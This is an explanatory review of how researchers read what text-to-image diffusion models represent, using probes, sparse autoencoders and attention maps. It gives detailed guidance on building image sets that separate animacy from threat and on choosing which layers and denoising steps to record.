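# Reading what image-generation models represent with sparse autoencoders, linear probes and attribution methods

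## What there is to read inside an image generator

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Along the way it computes many millions of intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode, such as whether they already indicate, halfway through a generation, that the picture will show an animal or something dangerous. Most open image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The tools for reading them came largely from work on language models and image classifiers. These tools don't always suit diffusion models, which repeat their computation many times for each picture and process both text and images.

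### From prompt to picture

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) describes each stage of the original Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022. Given the prompt "a snake on a path", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces about a word long. A text encoder, here a network of 12 blocks, then turns the tokens into a sequence of vectors, one for each token. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector at "path" also carries some information about the snake mentioned earlier. This sequence, called the embedding, summarizes the prompt and conditions the rest of the process.

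To save computation, Stable Diffusion works on a latent image instead of pixels. The latent image is a much smaller grid of numbers that a separate network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), can expand into a full picture. The program fills the grid with random numbers, or noise, and passes it 50 times through the denoiser, a network that takes the current latent image and the embedding and returns a slightly cleaner latent image. Each pass is one denoising step. Over these steps the grid goes from nearly pure noise to a nearly finished snake, and the decoder half of the VAE then turns it into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different snake from the same words, so Braunstein and colleagues generated 50 samples for every prompt they studied.

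Newer models keep this design but change its components. According to *DiT-Reward* (2026), the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent image should move next. The number of steps also varies widely. SDXL Turbo needs only one to four because its developers distilled it, training it to reach in a few steps what its parent model reaches in many. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives timings for a base model at 50 steps and a distilled one at 16. A description of what a model represents "at step 10" therefore has to include which model it is and the total number of steps.

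### CLIP and the other text encoders

The text encoder in the original Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for text and one for images, that map into the same vector space. For each batch of captioned images, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to every other caption in the batch (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*). The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a snake and the phrase "an image of a snake" are close together, so CLIP can classify the photograph by finding the nearest phrase, even though it was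 trained on captions rather than class labels.

Because both encoders share one space, an image can also guide a generator. In OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the open Kandinsky 2.2, an extra network translates the prompt into the CLIP embedding that a matching picture would have, and the denoiser works from that embedding. A user can skip the translation and supply the embedding of a real photograph. These models are convenient to study because, when the image embedding is the denoiser's only input besides noise and the step number, everything the prompt contributes to the picture passes through one vector.

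Text encoders have grown since CLIP. According to *DiT-Reward*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has three: Google's T5-XXL language model and two versions of CLIP. More recent generators often use a whole language model, or a vision-language model that reads images as well as text. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) pairs a 24-billion-parameter Mistral-3 vision-language model with a transformer denoiser, which has 32 billion parameters in the open-weight [dev] version. Alibaba's open Qwen-Image also has a transformer denoiser and takes its embedding from Qwen2.5-VL, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL and, like FLUX.2, joins the hidden states of several layers into one embedding. *Lens* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

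In the *Lens* experiments, a strong language encoder let the model follow prompts in languages that were absent from its image-caption training data. The denoiser never learned those languages, so the encoder must have converted the prompts into representations that the denoiser could already turn into images. A property that a tool reads from the denoiser may well have been computed by the encoder.

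Image generators have recently become smaller. Black Forest Labs lists FLUX 3 Image Klein at 5.6 billion parameters, Qwen-Image 2.1 at 7 billion and Krea 2 at 12.9 billion, not counting text encoders. Tom's Hardware reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that the Qwen model runs on older consumer graphics cards. This matters because researchers can't record activations from a model that runs only on someone else's server.

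### How the words reach the image

The two main denoiser designs are the U-Net and the transformer. Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL use U-Nets, and the 3.x versions use transformers. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) traces this change across the field.

A U-Net shrinks the latent image in stages, processes it at its smallest size in a middle section called the bottleneck, and then expands it again. In SDXL Turbo, the words of the prompt enter through cross-attention, which *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) locates in 11 blocks across the shrinking path, the bottleneck and the expanding path. Cross-attention works like a lookup. Each image position has a query and each prompt token has a key, and the better a key matches the query, the more of that token's content flows into that position. One position may draw mostly on "snake" and a position below it mostly on "path".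 The same blocks also contain self-attention, which passes information between image positions so that the snake's head and tail form one animal.

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and processes all of them through a long stack of layers at constant resolution, without the U-Net's shrinking and expanding. *E-MMDiT* (2025) cites studies that found the U-Net's shape was not essential. Most recent open models use a variant called the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MMDiT, which replaces cross-attention with joint attention, where every text token and image patch can attend to all the others. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes the layout of FLUX.1, the 2024 predecessor of FLUX.2, as 19 double-stream blocks, in which text and image have separate weights and interact only through joint attention, followed by 38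 single-stream blocks that process both together.

In a U-Net with cross-attention, the text vectors stay the same throughout denoising, but in an MMDiT they change from layer to layer and take in information from the half-formed image, so the vector at "snake" may come to describe the particular snake in the image. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the prompt also affects the image by a route that bypasses attention. These models combine a single CLIP summary of the whole prompt with the step number and use the result to rescale the activations in every block.

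### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser left to itself follows the prompt only loosely. Most diffusion models strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which runs the denoiser twice at each denoising step: a conditional pass with the real prompt and an unconditional pass with an empty one. Call the two outputs *c* and *u*. The difference *c* − *u* is what the prompt contributed, and the sampler exaggerates it:

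guided output = *u* + *w*(*c* − *u*)

With *w* = 1, this is the conditional output. Larger values push the picture further towards "snake" and "path", but make the results somewhat less varied.

Guidance doubles the number of activations and complicates any attempt to change them. Surkov and colleagues found that adding the same feature to both passes made its effects inhibit each other, and the formula suggests why. Suppose, for simplicity, that adding the feature shifts the output of each pass by the same small amount δ. Adding it to both passes moves the guided output by only δ, because the difference *c* − *u* does not change. Adding it to the conditional pass alone moves the guided output by *w*δ. Surkov and colleagues add the feature in the conditional pass and subtract it in the unconditional one, which moves the guided output by (2*w* − 1)δ, or 9δ when *w* is 5. An experimenter who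 added a feature to both passes could easily conclude, wrongly, that it does nothing.

Some models avoid the double pass. According to its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* was trained with guidance distillation, which teaches a model to produce guided output directly. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default.

### Activations, directions and superposition

Researchers can record an image generator's activations. Each activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer, one position and one denoising step for one input. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, this vector has 2,432 entries. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks and, for a 512 × 512 image, keeps 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. Recording one vector per block and position at each of the four steps that Mazur and colleagues used gives about 350,000 activations for one image. Each layer adds its output to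 a running total, called the residual stream, so an activation taken from the stream also contains what earlier layers added.

The individual entries of an activation vector rarely mean anything a person could name. Most reading tools instead assume that a property corresponds to a direction. For example, subtracting the average activation over many pictures of sticks from the average over many pictures of snakes gives a direction that points from "stick" to "snake". The dot product of a new activation with that direction gives a score that is high for a snake and low for a stick. Some properties may not lie along any single direction, and linear tools will miss these or detect them only in part.

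CLIP maps text and images into a shared space, so any phrase defines a direction in that space. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to label the image encoder's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They searched a pool of descriptions for those that best accounted for the variation in each head's output. For one late head, all five top descriptions concerned animals, including dogs, cats and a dragonfly. Other heads matched colours, shapes or counting, but many had no such clear role. ChatGPT generated the pool, and a head could only receive a label that was in it.

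A space of 2,432 dimensions has at most 2,432 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but a model that can draw nearly anything has to represent far more properties than that. It can do so by using directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Two random directions in 2,432 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude, so a very large number of them fit with little interference, as long as few are active at once. An image of a snake on a path, for example, needs only a few of the properties the model can represent, such as scales, gravel and shadow. Because of superposition, one entry of the vector takes part in many properties, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which Surkov and colleagues call polysemanticity.

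Superposition remains a hypothesis about image generators. Surkov and colleagues represented SDXL Turbo activations of 1,280 numbers using a dictionary of 5,120 directions, with 160 in use at a time. Many of the directions were interpretable, as one would expect under superposition. This is not proof, because reconstruction improved steadily as they allowed more directions, and a bigger dictionary will fit almost any data better.

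### What each tool answers

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to frozen activations. Its score on held-out examples shows whether a property that somebody has already named and labelled can be predicted from an activation.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is used to find out what the activations contain when nobody has a list of properties to look for. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A person or a language model then has to work out what each feature stands for.

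An attention map shows which parts of the picture drew on a given word, such as "snake", by plotting the attention weights between that word and every image position. It leaves out anything that influenced the picture by another route, like the CLIP summary in FLUX.1.

Integrated gradients measure how much each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, raised or lowered a chosen score compared with a neutral baseline. The method adds up the score's sensitivity to each part along a path from the baseline to the real input, so the parts' contributions sum to the total change in the score.

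### Readable and used

A property is readable if a tool can predict it from activations, and it is used if changing that information changes the picture accordingly. Papers often treat evidence that a property is readable as evidence that it is used. Braunstein and colleagues trained probes to predict how people rate objects on 229 attributes, such as whether the object is dangerous, and 99.74% of the probes on the final latent image did better than chance at the usual 5% level. They take statistical significance of this kind to mean that "the network has a meaningful understanding" of an attribute, but the regressions show only that the information is readable.

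Evidence that a model uses a representation comes from interventions. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the CLIP heads associated with a misleading cue in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background tends to match the kind of bird. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 48% to 73%, so the classifier had been relying on those heads. Surkov and colleagues ran an equivalent test on image generation. They added single SAE features to chosen regions during denoising, and the picture changed in those regions.

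A probe can find information that the denoiser doesn't use. Similarly, a postmark shows where a letter was posted, but changing it wouldn't affect delivery, which depends on the address. In the activations behind "a snake on a path", a probe might find danger only because danger goes with snakes, while the denoiser draws the coils and scales from other information. A high probe score wouldn't show whether the denoiser uses the danger direction. Only changing that direction during generation could show this.

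## Defining animacy and threat and building the test images

Training a probe for danger requires activations from pictures labelled dangerous or safe. The probe will learn whatever separates the two groups, whether or not that is danger. This problem is worse for "animate" and "threatening", because each word covers several properties that usually occur together.

### What counts as animate

A cow is alive, looks like an animal and can act. A tree is only alive, a plush toy only looks like an animal, and a robot can perhaps act without being alive. Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, treated being alive, looking like an animal and being able to act as separate properties, and added mobility and unpredictability. They asked 11 people to name things that fitted each combination of the five properties, and got answers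 for 29 of the 32 combinations. Another 26 people rated 300 pictures of such things, and a search algorithm chose 128 of the pictures to make the ratings as independent as possible. The properties were still correlated in the chosen set, but only up to 0.36, compared with up to 0.64 in random selections.

Nineteen new participants then rated the 128 pictures on scales from −10 to 10. They agreed most about whether a thing looked like an animal and least about whether it had agency, the ability to act. A robot was one of the pictures they disagreed about. They also rated how "animate" each picture was. These ratings mostly followed those for being alive and having agency, and participants agreed on them less than on any of the five specific properties except agency. Asking people whether something is alive therefore gives a more consistent label than asking whether it is animate.

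A yes-or-no label also hides degrees of animacy. People tend to see a monkey as more animate than an insect, and Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, studied a similar continuum in brain activity. How clearly an animal showed typical animal features and how far people saw it as an agent contributed separately to its place on that continuum. It is better to keep the original ratings and choose a cut-off only when a method needs one. With graded labels, a researcher can check whether a probe's score rises gradually from spoon to beetle to monkey or jumps when the picture contains eyes.

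### The cow mug

In ordinary photographs, nearly everything that looks like an animal is one, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either animacy or animal appearance. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) separates the two with nine sets of three pictures. Each set has an animal, an ordinary object, and a version of the object shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The cow-shaped mug belongs with the mug if the pictures are sorted by animacy, but with the cow if they are sorted by appearance.

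Bracci and colleagues measured how differently people, brains and image classifiers responded to each pair of the 27 pictures, and correlated the results with the patterns expected from sorting by animacy and by appearance. People who arranged the pictures by similarity, using any criteria they liked, mostly followed animacy (a correlation of 0.66) but also appearance (0.41). Two image classifiers, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, followed only animacy. The correlations for VGG-19 were 0.73 with animacy and −0.04 with appearance, and those for GoogLeNet were 0.55 and −0.01. Both networks had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 specific categories, but not to tell animate from inanimate things.

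In the brain scans, by contrast, appearance predicted activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, better than animacy did, even while participants were answering the question "does this image depict a living animal?" *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* (Chen, Leys and colleagues, 2023) tracked the timing with EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The first responses to animal-shaped objects closely resembled the responses to animals, and activity reflecting what the objects really were came later and was weaker. Whether a measurement finds appearance or animacy can therefore depend on when it is taken as well as where, and this may also apply to a denoiser that runs for 50 steps.

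How a network treats a cow mug also depends on its training. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, repeated the test with 33 pictures of each kind. AlexNet, an older image classifier, grouped the animal-shaped objects with ordinary objects. After further training in which such objects counted as animals, it grouped new ones with animals. CLIP's image encoder placed them between the two groups, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.37 for the two ways of sorting. None of these networks generates pictures, so the results don't show what a denoiser does. A test of whether a direction represents animacy has to include lookalikes.

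### What counts as threatening

"Threat" is an even looser word. It can mean danger (something in the picture could hurt somebody), violence (one person is hurting another), or the fear a viewer feels. An image can have one of these without the others. A viper asleep on a rock is dangerous but not violent, and a harmless house spider frightens many people. Developers also sort content by safety policies, which use different categories. A policy may restrict nudity, which isn't dangerous, and allow snakes, so prompts labelled "unsafe" under that policy are a poor source of labels for danger.

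Dhum, Herwig and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary and Modern Image Content Differentially Influence the Processing of Emotional Pictures*, define threat as the anticipation of possible harm from a source close by in space and time. Other studies use the word differently:

- *Nocturnal Risk Assessment and Its Association With Anxiety Symptoms* averages two ratings, one for whether the picture scared the viewer and one for whether its content could hurt someone. A middling score could come from a frightening but harmless mask or from a dangerous but dull electrical socket.
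- *Anticipatory attentional avoidance in learned threat associations* uses pictures of syringes, surgery, blood draws and injuries. They average 4.18 for threat and 3.74 for disgust on nine-point scales, while the neutral pictures average below 1.6 on both. A probe trained on them could be reading disgust.
- In *Line-Drawn Scenes Provide Sufficient Information for Discrimination of Threat and Mere Negativity*, the "Deadly Threat" category contains no natural predators at all. Most of its pictures show people pointing weapons at the viewer.

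A tool could easily work on one of these sets and fail on another without either result being wrong. "Danger to a viewer or a person" is probably the most useful definition of threat for reading an image generator, because it is about what the picture shows, and raters can judge it even when they feel no fear.

Psychologists also distinguish evolved threats, such as snakes, from modern ones, such as guns. Dhum and colleagues showed 41 people pictures of predatory animals and pictures of guns, knives and accidents. They rated both kinds about equally arousing (4.97 and 5.07 out of 9). They rated the modern threats as more unpleasant (2.78 versus 3.93, where 9 is most positive), but the evolved threats produced more activity in the amygdala, a brain structure that responds to emotionally significant things. In *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats*, car crashes and electricity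 evoked unexpectedly strong fear.

Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, measured skin resistance, which drops when people sweat, in 119 people. Participants reacted most often to pictures of heights, followed by snakes, firearms and airborne disease. Evolved threats had a slight advantage overall, but snakes and heights differed in several ways.

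So whether a threat is evolved or modern does little to predict how threatening people will find it. The distinction is still useful for interpreting probes. The evolved threats in these sets are mostly animals and the modern ones are mostly objects, so a probe that detects snakes but misses guns may be detecting animacy rather than threat. Heights are a helpful exception, since a cliff edge is an evolved threat with no animal in it.

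### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to obtain are ratings of nouns. People read the word "snake" and rate how dangerous a snake is, as in the ratings that Braunstein and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion. Researchers can reuse such ratings for any model. But a noun rating describes a typical snake, so a striking cobra and a smiling cartoon snake get the same number. Labeling by prompt category is just as quick. The researcher writes a list of threatening prompts and a list of safe ones, then gives every picture the label of its prompt.

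The trouble with both is that the picture may not match the words. The model may draw the path and leave out the snake. It may draw a baseball bat when the writer meant the animal, or include a snake because the prompt said "no snakes". Suppose a researcher generates 100 pictures from prompts about snakes and 100 from prompts about ropes, and 10 of the snake pictures contain no snake. A tool that correctly reported the contents of every picture would disagree with 10 of the 200 labels and score 95%, which is lower than the 100% scored by a tool that only detected the word "snake" in the embedding.

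If the question is what the text embedding contains, the label should describe the prompt. For the denoiser, it should describe the finished picture, even when an activation from an early step is used to predict what the picture will show. Researchers can reasonably discard pictures that don't match their prompts if they report how many they discarded, because those are the pictures that could have shown whether a tool was detecting the prompt's words or the picture's content.

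Ratings of images avoid the mismatch, but they cost more and contain other mistakes. In *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes*, Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs for one second each and asked them to press a button to indicate whether the most salient object was animate. Their accuracy averaged 83.7%. Some of the errors were probably due to haste, but some photographs, such as one of a man on a motorbike, have no obvious right answer. Only one participant rated each photograph, so averaging can't remove the errors. Several slower ratings per picture would give better labels and show which pictures people disagree about.

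Automatic classifiers can label any number of pictures, but their labels reflect biases from their training. A classifier like VGG-19 would probably label the cow mug an object, while one built on CLIP might label it an object or an animal. Duyck and colleagues gave the nine lookalikes from the Bracci set to a captioning program based on CLIP, and it identified only four as animal-shaped objects. It described the cow mug as a coffee cup "with a cow on it", and another caption described a large owl sitting on a table. If the generator also uses CLIP, a probe may agree with CLIP labels because both depend on the same quirk of CLIP, such as a tendency to confuse ropes with snakes. The labels can be checked against a sample of human ratings, weighted towards the difficult pictures.

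### When animacy passes for threat

Even with good labels, a test can mislead if threatening pictures show animals much more often than safe ones do. If 90 of 100 threatening pictures show animals and only 10 of 100 safe pictures do, a rule that calls every animal picture threatening and every other picture safe will be 90% accurate. On a set where half the pictures in each group show animals, the same rule will be 50% accurate, which is chance. Animacy is a confound in the first set, so the 90% is no evidence that the rule detects threat.

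Published image sets have this confound. The evolved threats in the study by Dhum and colleagues are predatory animals, and the matching neutral pictures are landscapes, forests and flowers, so a tool that detected animals would separate the two perfectly. White, Adalio and colleagues (2014) found in *The amygdala's response to face and emotional information* that the amygdala responds more to faces than to objects, and they cite earlier studies that found the same for animals. Some of the extra amygdala activity that Dhum and colleagues found for snakes and bears may therefore have come from their being animals rather than from their being evolved threats.

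### Building the crossed set

The remedy is to cross the two properties, so that every combination appears equally often:

| | Threatening | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Animate** | snake, bear, shark | rabbit, duck, cow |
| **Inanimate** | gun, knife, cliff edge | spoon, mug, suitcase |

The "every animal is threatening" rule gets all the snakes and spoons right and all the rabbits and guns wrong. Accuracy is therefore worth reporting for each of the four groups as well as overall. An overall score of 75% could come from a tool that still relies heavily on animacy, getting every snake and spoon right but only half of the rabbits and guns.

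White and colleagues used a set with this layout, with 20 pictures in each group: fearful faces, neutral faces, threatening objects such as guns, and neutral objects such as mugs. The set doesn't quite fit the present purpose, because a fearful face suggests danger nearby but the person showing it isn't dangerous. All the animate pictures are also faces, so the set can't distinguish an animacy detector from a face detector.

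They matched the faces and objects for pleasantness, arousal and brightness, and reported that none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Calculated from their figures, the remaining difference in arousal is about 0.37 standard deviations. A comparison of 40 pictures with 40 can easily miss a difference of that size, and a probe might still use it, so the size of each difference is more informative than its significance.

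Backgrounds are the most obvious thing to match. Štolhoferová and colleagues' snake pictures show the animals in their natural habitats, but their control pictures show single leaves on plain grey, so a tool tested on them could score perfectly by detecting grey. Labels also have to cover everything in the frame. Somebody is holding the gun in 23 of their 28 firearm pictures, so those pictures aren't inanimate.

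Test images are easier to match when they come from an image generator than when they are photographs. The researcher can change only the noun in a prompt such as "a photo of a snake on a path", and reusing the same starting noise often keeps the layout similar too. The finished pictures still need checking, because the model may put a rabbit in long grass and show a gun in close-up. The researcher can compare their average colour, the share of the frame that the object fills, the angle of view and the number of visible faces. Faces are hard to match because they usually go with animacy, but including some animals seen from behind and some objects with painted faces will break that link.

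A quick test for leaks is to try to predict the label from the picture's average colour alone, or from a tiny blurred copy. If either works much better than chance, the set needs more matching. Bracci and colleagues had a similar check in their brain scans, where they found no sign of either way of sorting in the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple patterns such as edges.

Eyes, legs and fur are a large part of what makes something look like an animal, so matching the images on all of them would leave no animal appearance to detect. Lookalikes, such as the cow mug for animacy and a rubber snake or water pistol for threat, are a better control because they look alive or dangerous but aren't. A few pictures of unpleasant but harmless things, such as rotting fruit, would also help, since the four basic groups can't separate threat from unpleasantness.

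### Holding out whole categories

A perfectly balanced set can still give misleading results if it contains only four nouns. If the researcher trains a probe on a random 80% of the pictures and tests it on the rest, both parts will contain snakes and guns. A probe that recognises those two things and labels them threatening will then score 100%, even if it can't detect threat in general. To prevent this, the researcher must keep all the pictures of a category on the same side of the split. For example, they might train the probe on snakes, bears, guns and knives and test it on sharks and cliff edges, with safe categories divided in the same way.

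Bracci and colleagues trained a classifier on brain data for eight of their nine sets of pictures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each set. With data from the ventral cortex, the classifier told animals, objects and lookalikes apart better than chance, although it did worst on the lookalikes. With data from the primary visual cortex, it did no better than chance.

The held-out categories must differ substantially from the training ones. Gong and colleagues mention that ImageNet, the photograph collection they used, has about 130 categories of dog, and testing on terriers after training on spaniels proves very little. The same is true of cobras and vipers.

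The test also needs many held-out categories. Suppose it has four, with 50 pictures of each. If a probe treats all sharks alike and all mugs alike, its score depends on four decisions, not 200, and guessing gets all four right once in 16 attempts. With 20 categories, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million. *Does Threat Have an Advantage After All?* gives an example from psychology. When the only threatening objects were a snake and a gun, people found them faster than neutral objects, but the difference disappeared with three objects in each category.

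In a tougher version, the researcher trains a threat probe only on the dangerous and safe animals in the crossed set and tests it only on the dangerous and safe objects. A probe that has learned to detect animacy, or teeth and claws, will give the same answer for guns and spoons and score 50%. Success would be strong evidence that the activations represent danger in a general way. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might represent dangerous animals and dangerous objects along different directions. The researcher can test for this by training a second probe on objects alone. If that probe works on kinds of weapon absent from its training data, the activations contain information about dangerous objects, and the first probe used the wrong direction for them.

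## Choosing which activations to record

Generating one image can take 50 denoising steps, each through dozens of layers, so storing every activation is impractical. The choice of which to record limits what a probe can find. Activations from the text encoder reflect only what the prompt implies, while those from late in denoising also reflect the image being generated.

### The embedding or the denoiser

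The text embedding takes the least work to record. It doesn't depend on the starting noise, so one recording covers every picture made from a prompt. For the same reason, it contains no information about how those pictures differ. Given "an animal on a path", a model may draw a snake from one starting noise and a rabbit from another, and no probe on the text embedding could predict which. An image embedding, as in Kandinsky 2.2, describes a more specific picture and may already determine which animal appears.

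The text-encoder layer to record is the one whose output the denoiser receives, because an earlier layer might contain information about danger that never reaches the denoiser. Some generators use several encoder layers at once, and then it is best to record each separately. *Semantic Routing* (2026) let a transformer denoiser learn how much weight to give each layer of its language-model encoder. The weights changed with the denoising step and the depth of the denoiser block, so no single encoder layer would have been the right choice throughout.

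### Counting the numbers

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, recorded activations from three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4: the bottleneck and its nearest neighbours on the shrinking and expanding paths. The bottleneck has 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each, or 81,920 in all. The other two blocks have 16 × 16 positions and produce 327,680 numbers each. One pass through the denoiser gives 737,280 numbers in total. Over 50 steps with two guidance passes each, a picture produces about 74 million numbers, or 147 megabytes at two bytes per number. Recording these three blocks for ten thousand pictures would take about 1.5 terabytes.

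Recording every position also makes overfitting more likely, because a linear probe has a weight for every number it reads. With 81,920 weights and a few hundred training pictures, it can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers therefore usually pool the activations, most often by averaging over all positions, which reduces the bottleneck to 1,280 numbers. A probe with 1,280 weights can still overfit a small set of pictures, but the overfitting is much easier to manage.

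Averaging discards the positions of objects, so a knife held against someone's throat may produce nearly the same average as a knife across the room. It also dilutes small objects. If one entry of the activation is 10 wherever there is a snake and 0 elsewhere, a snake covering 3 of the 64 bottleneck positions gives an average of 0.47, and one covering half of them gives 5. A probe trained on these averages could measure the snake's size, which is another reason to match how much of the frame the objects fill.

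*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), which describes a detector for unsafe prompts, keeps a second summary, the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value. In the snake example, this is 2.2 for the small snake and 7.1 for the large one, so the small snake stands out more than it does in the average.

Keeping every position doesn't necessarily give better results. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) probed diffusion models that plan a car's route. In one planner, keeping all the positions had no consistent advantage over averaging them, and did worse in one of the two camera set-ups.

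### What the first step already contains

Tinaz and colleagues kept the positions separate to find out how early the layout of a picture becomes readable. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of block, guidance pass and moment in denoising (the first, middle and last steps), using 200,000 prompts. To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 other prompts and used image-recognition software to name and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active matched the object's outline closely enough.

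To predict where a church will appear, for example, they take the strongest features at each position and look up the objects associated with them. They convert the objects' names into word vectors, which are close together for related words, and mark the positions where the result is close to "church". They then compare the marked area with the church in the finished picture using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together.

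On 5,000 new prompts, bottleneck activations from the first step scored about 0.26, the score two shapes of equal size get when they share about 41% of their area. The match is rough, but at that step the model's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable. The score levelled off by the middle step, partly because the automatic outlines were imprecise. Of the three blocks, the one on the expanding path gave the most accurate outlines, and the bottleneck, with its coarse grid, gave the least accurate.

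The 0.26 should be compared with a baseline. Main subjects are often near the middle of a picture, so always guessing the middle would also score above zero. The method is also given the noun to look for, so it tests whether the activations show where the church will be, but not whether they show that the picture will contain one.

A prompt seldom specifies where things go, so much of the layout must come from the starting noise. *From Seeds to Semantics* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the picture can be predicted from that noise alone. The study used small generators without prompts and a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same noise into the same picture. A neural network given only the starting noise predicted whether the generated face would be smiling with 60.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%. For comparison, another network was trained on finished faces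 with fresh noise of the same strength added, and it scored 50.4%. The generator had therefore linked certain patterns of noise to smiles.

A probe can therefore beat chance at the first step without reading anything the denoiser has computed. Training the same kind of probe on the raw starting noise and comparing the scores controls for this. Zhang and colleagues did so with their planners. For one planner, a linear probe on the noise was close to chance at predicting which of two routes would turn out better. A probe on activations from the first pass was right for 64.7% of pairs with one camera and 59.2% with four, so the network had made the information easier to read.

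If the prompt mentions the property being probed, a probe on the text embedding is the more important baseline. The conditional pass receives the word "snake" from the first step, so a probe on its activations could detect the word before the image contains a snake.

### What edits change at each stage

Tinaz and colleagues also changed the activations during generation. In one test, they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. Across ten objects, this worked 80% of the time early in denoising, 35% in the middle and 23% at the end, compared with 25% by chance. By the middle step the layout was mostly fixed, and one attempt to move a book turned a teacup into a book.

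The second test added a feature across the whole picture to change its style, for example to a cartoon or a painting. The edit counted as a success if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the target style by any amount.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
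| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, middle edits changed the style but kept the layout, and late edits changed only fine texture. A random change would raise the similarity about half the time, so the success rates overstate how well the edits worked. Edit strengths also differed between stages (4,000 for early layout edits and 400 for middle ones), which could explain some of the difference in results.

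Whether something is an animal probably depends on both the layout and the finer detail. These experiments don't show at which step this becomes fixed, but they suggest recording early and middle steps, because an edit at the last step may no longer be able to change a property that is readable there.

### Which layer

Researchers have been comparing layers and noise levels since the early 2020s. According to Zhang and colleagues, Baranchuk and colleagues studied U-Net blocks at different denoising steps, and Xiang and colleagues measured how well linear probes worked at each layer and noise level. This early work found that the usefulness of activations for recognition rises with layer depth and then falls. The usual explanation was that layers progress from coarse information to fine, so the best layer is the one whose level of detail suits the task.

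In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) found support for this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They added noise to real photographs, passed them through the denoiser once with an empty prompt, and trained small classifiers on the activations. The classifiers distinguished cat and dog breeds with 70.0% accuracy using activations from the bottleneck and 88.6% using those from up_ft1, a block on the expanding path. The gap was much smaller on Caltech-101, a dataset of broad categories such as elephants and sailing ships. SAE features from the bottleneck also matched these broad categories better than features from up_ft1 did. Classifier accuracy fell sharply in the block after up_ft1.

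The best noise level also depended on the task. Breeds were easiest to read from almost clean photographs (noise level 25 out of 1,000), while SAE features matched the Caltech-101 categories best at level 200. Kim and colleagues measured this match by how much the class numbers varied among the pictures that activated a feature most. Class numbers are arbitrary, so the classifier accuracies are better evidence.

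On the breeds, at noise level 25, block 14 of DiT, an early diffusion transformer with 28 blocks, matched up_ft1 at 88.6%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached 84.7%, and DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels instead of a latent image, reached 84.1%. The choice of layer made more difference than the choice of model, changing the result by 28 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

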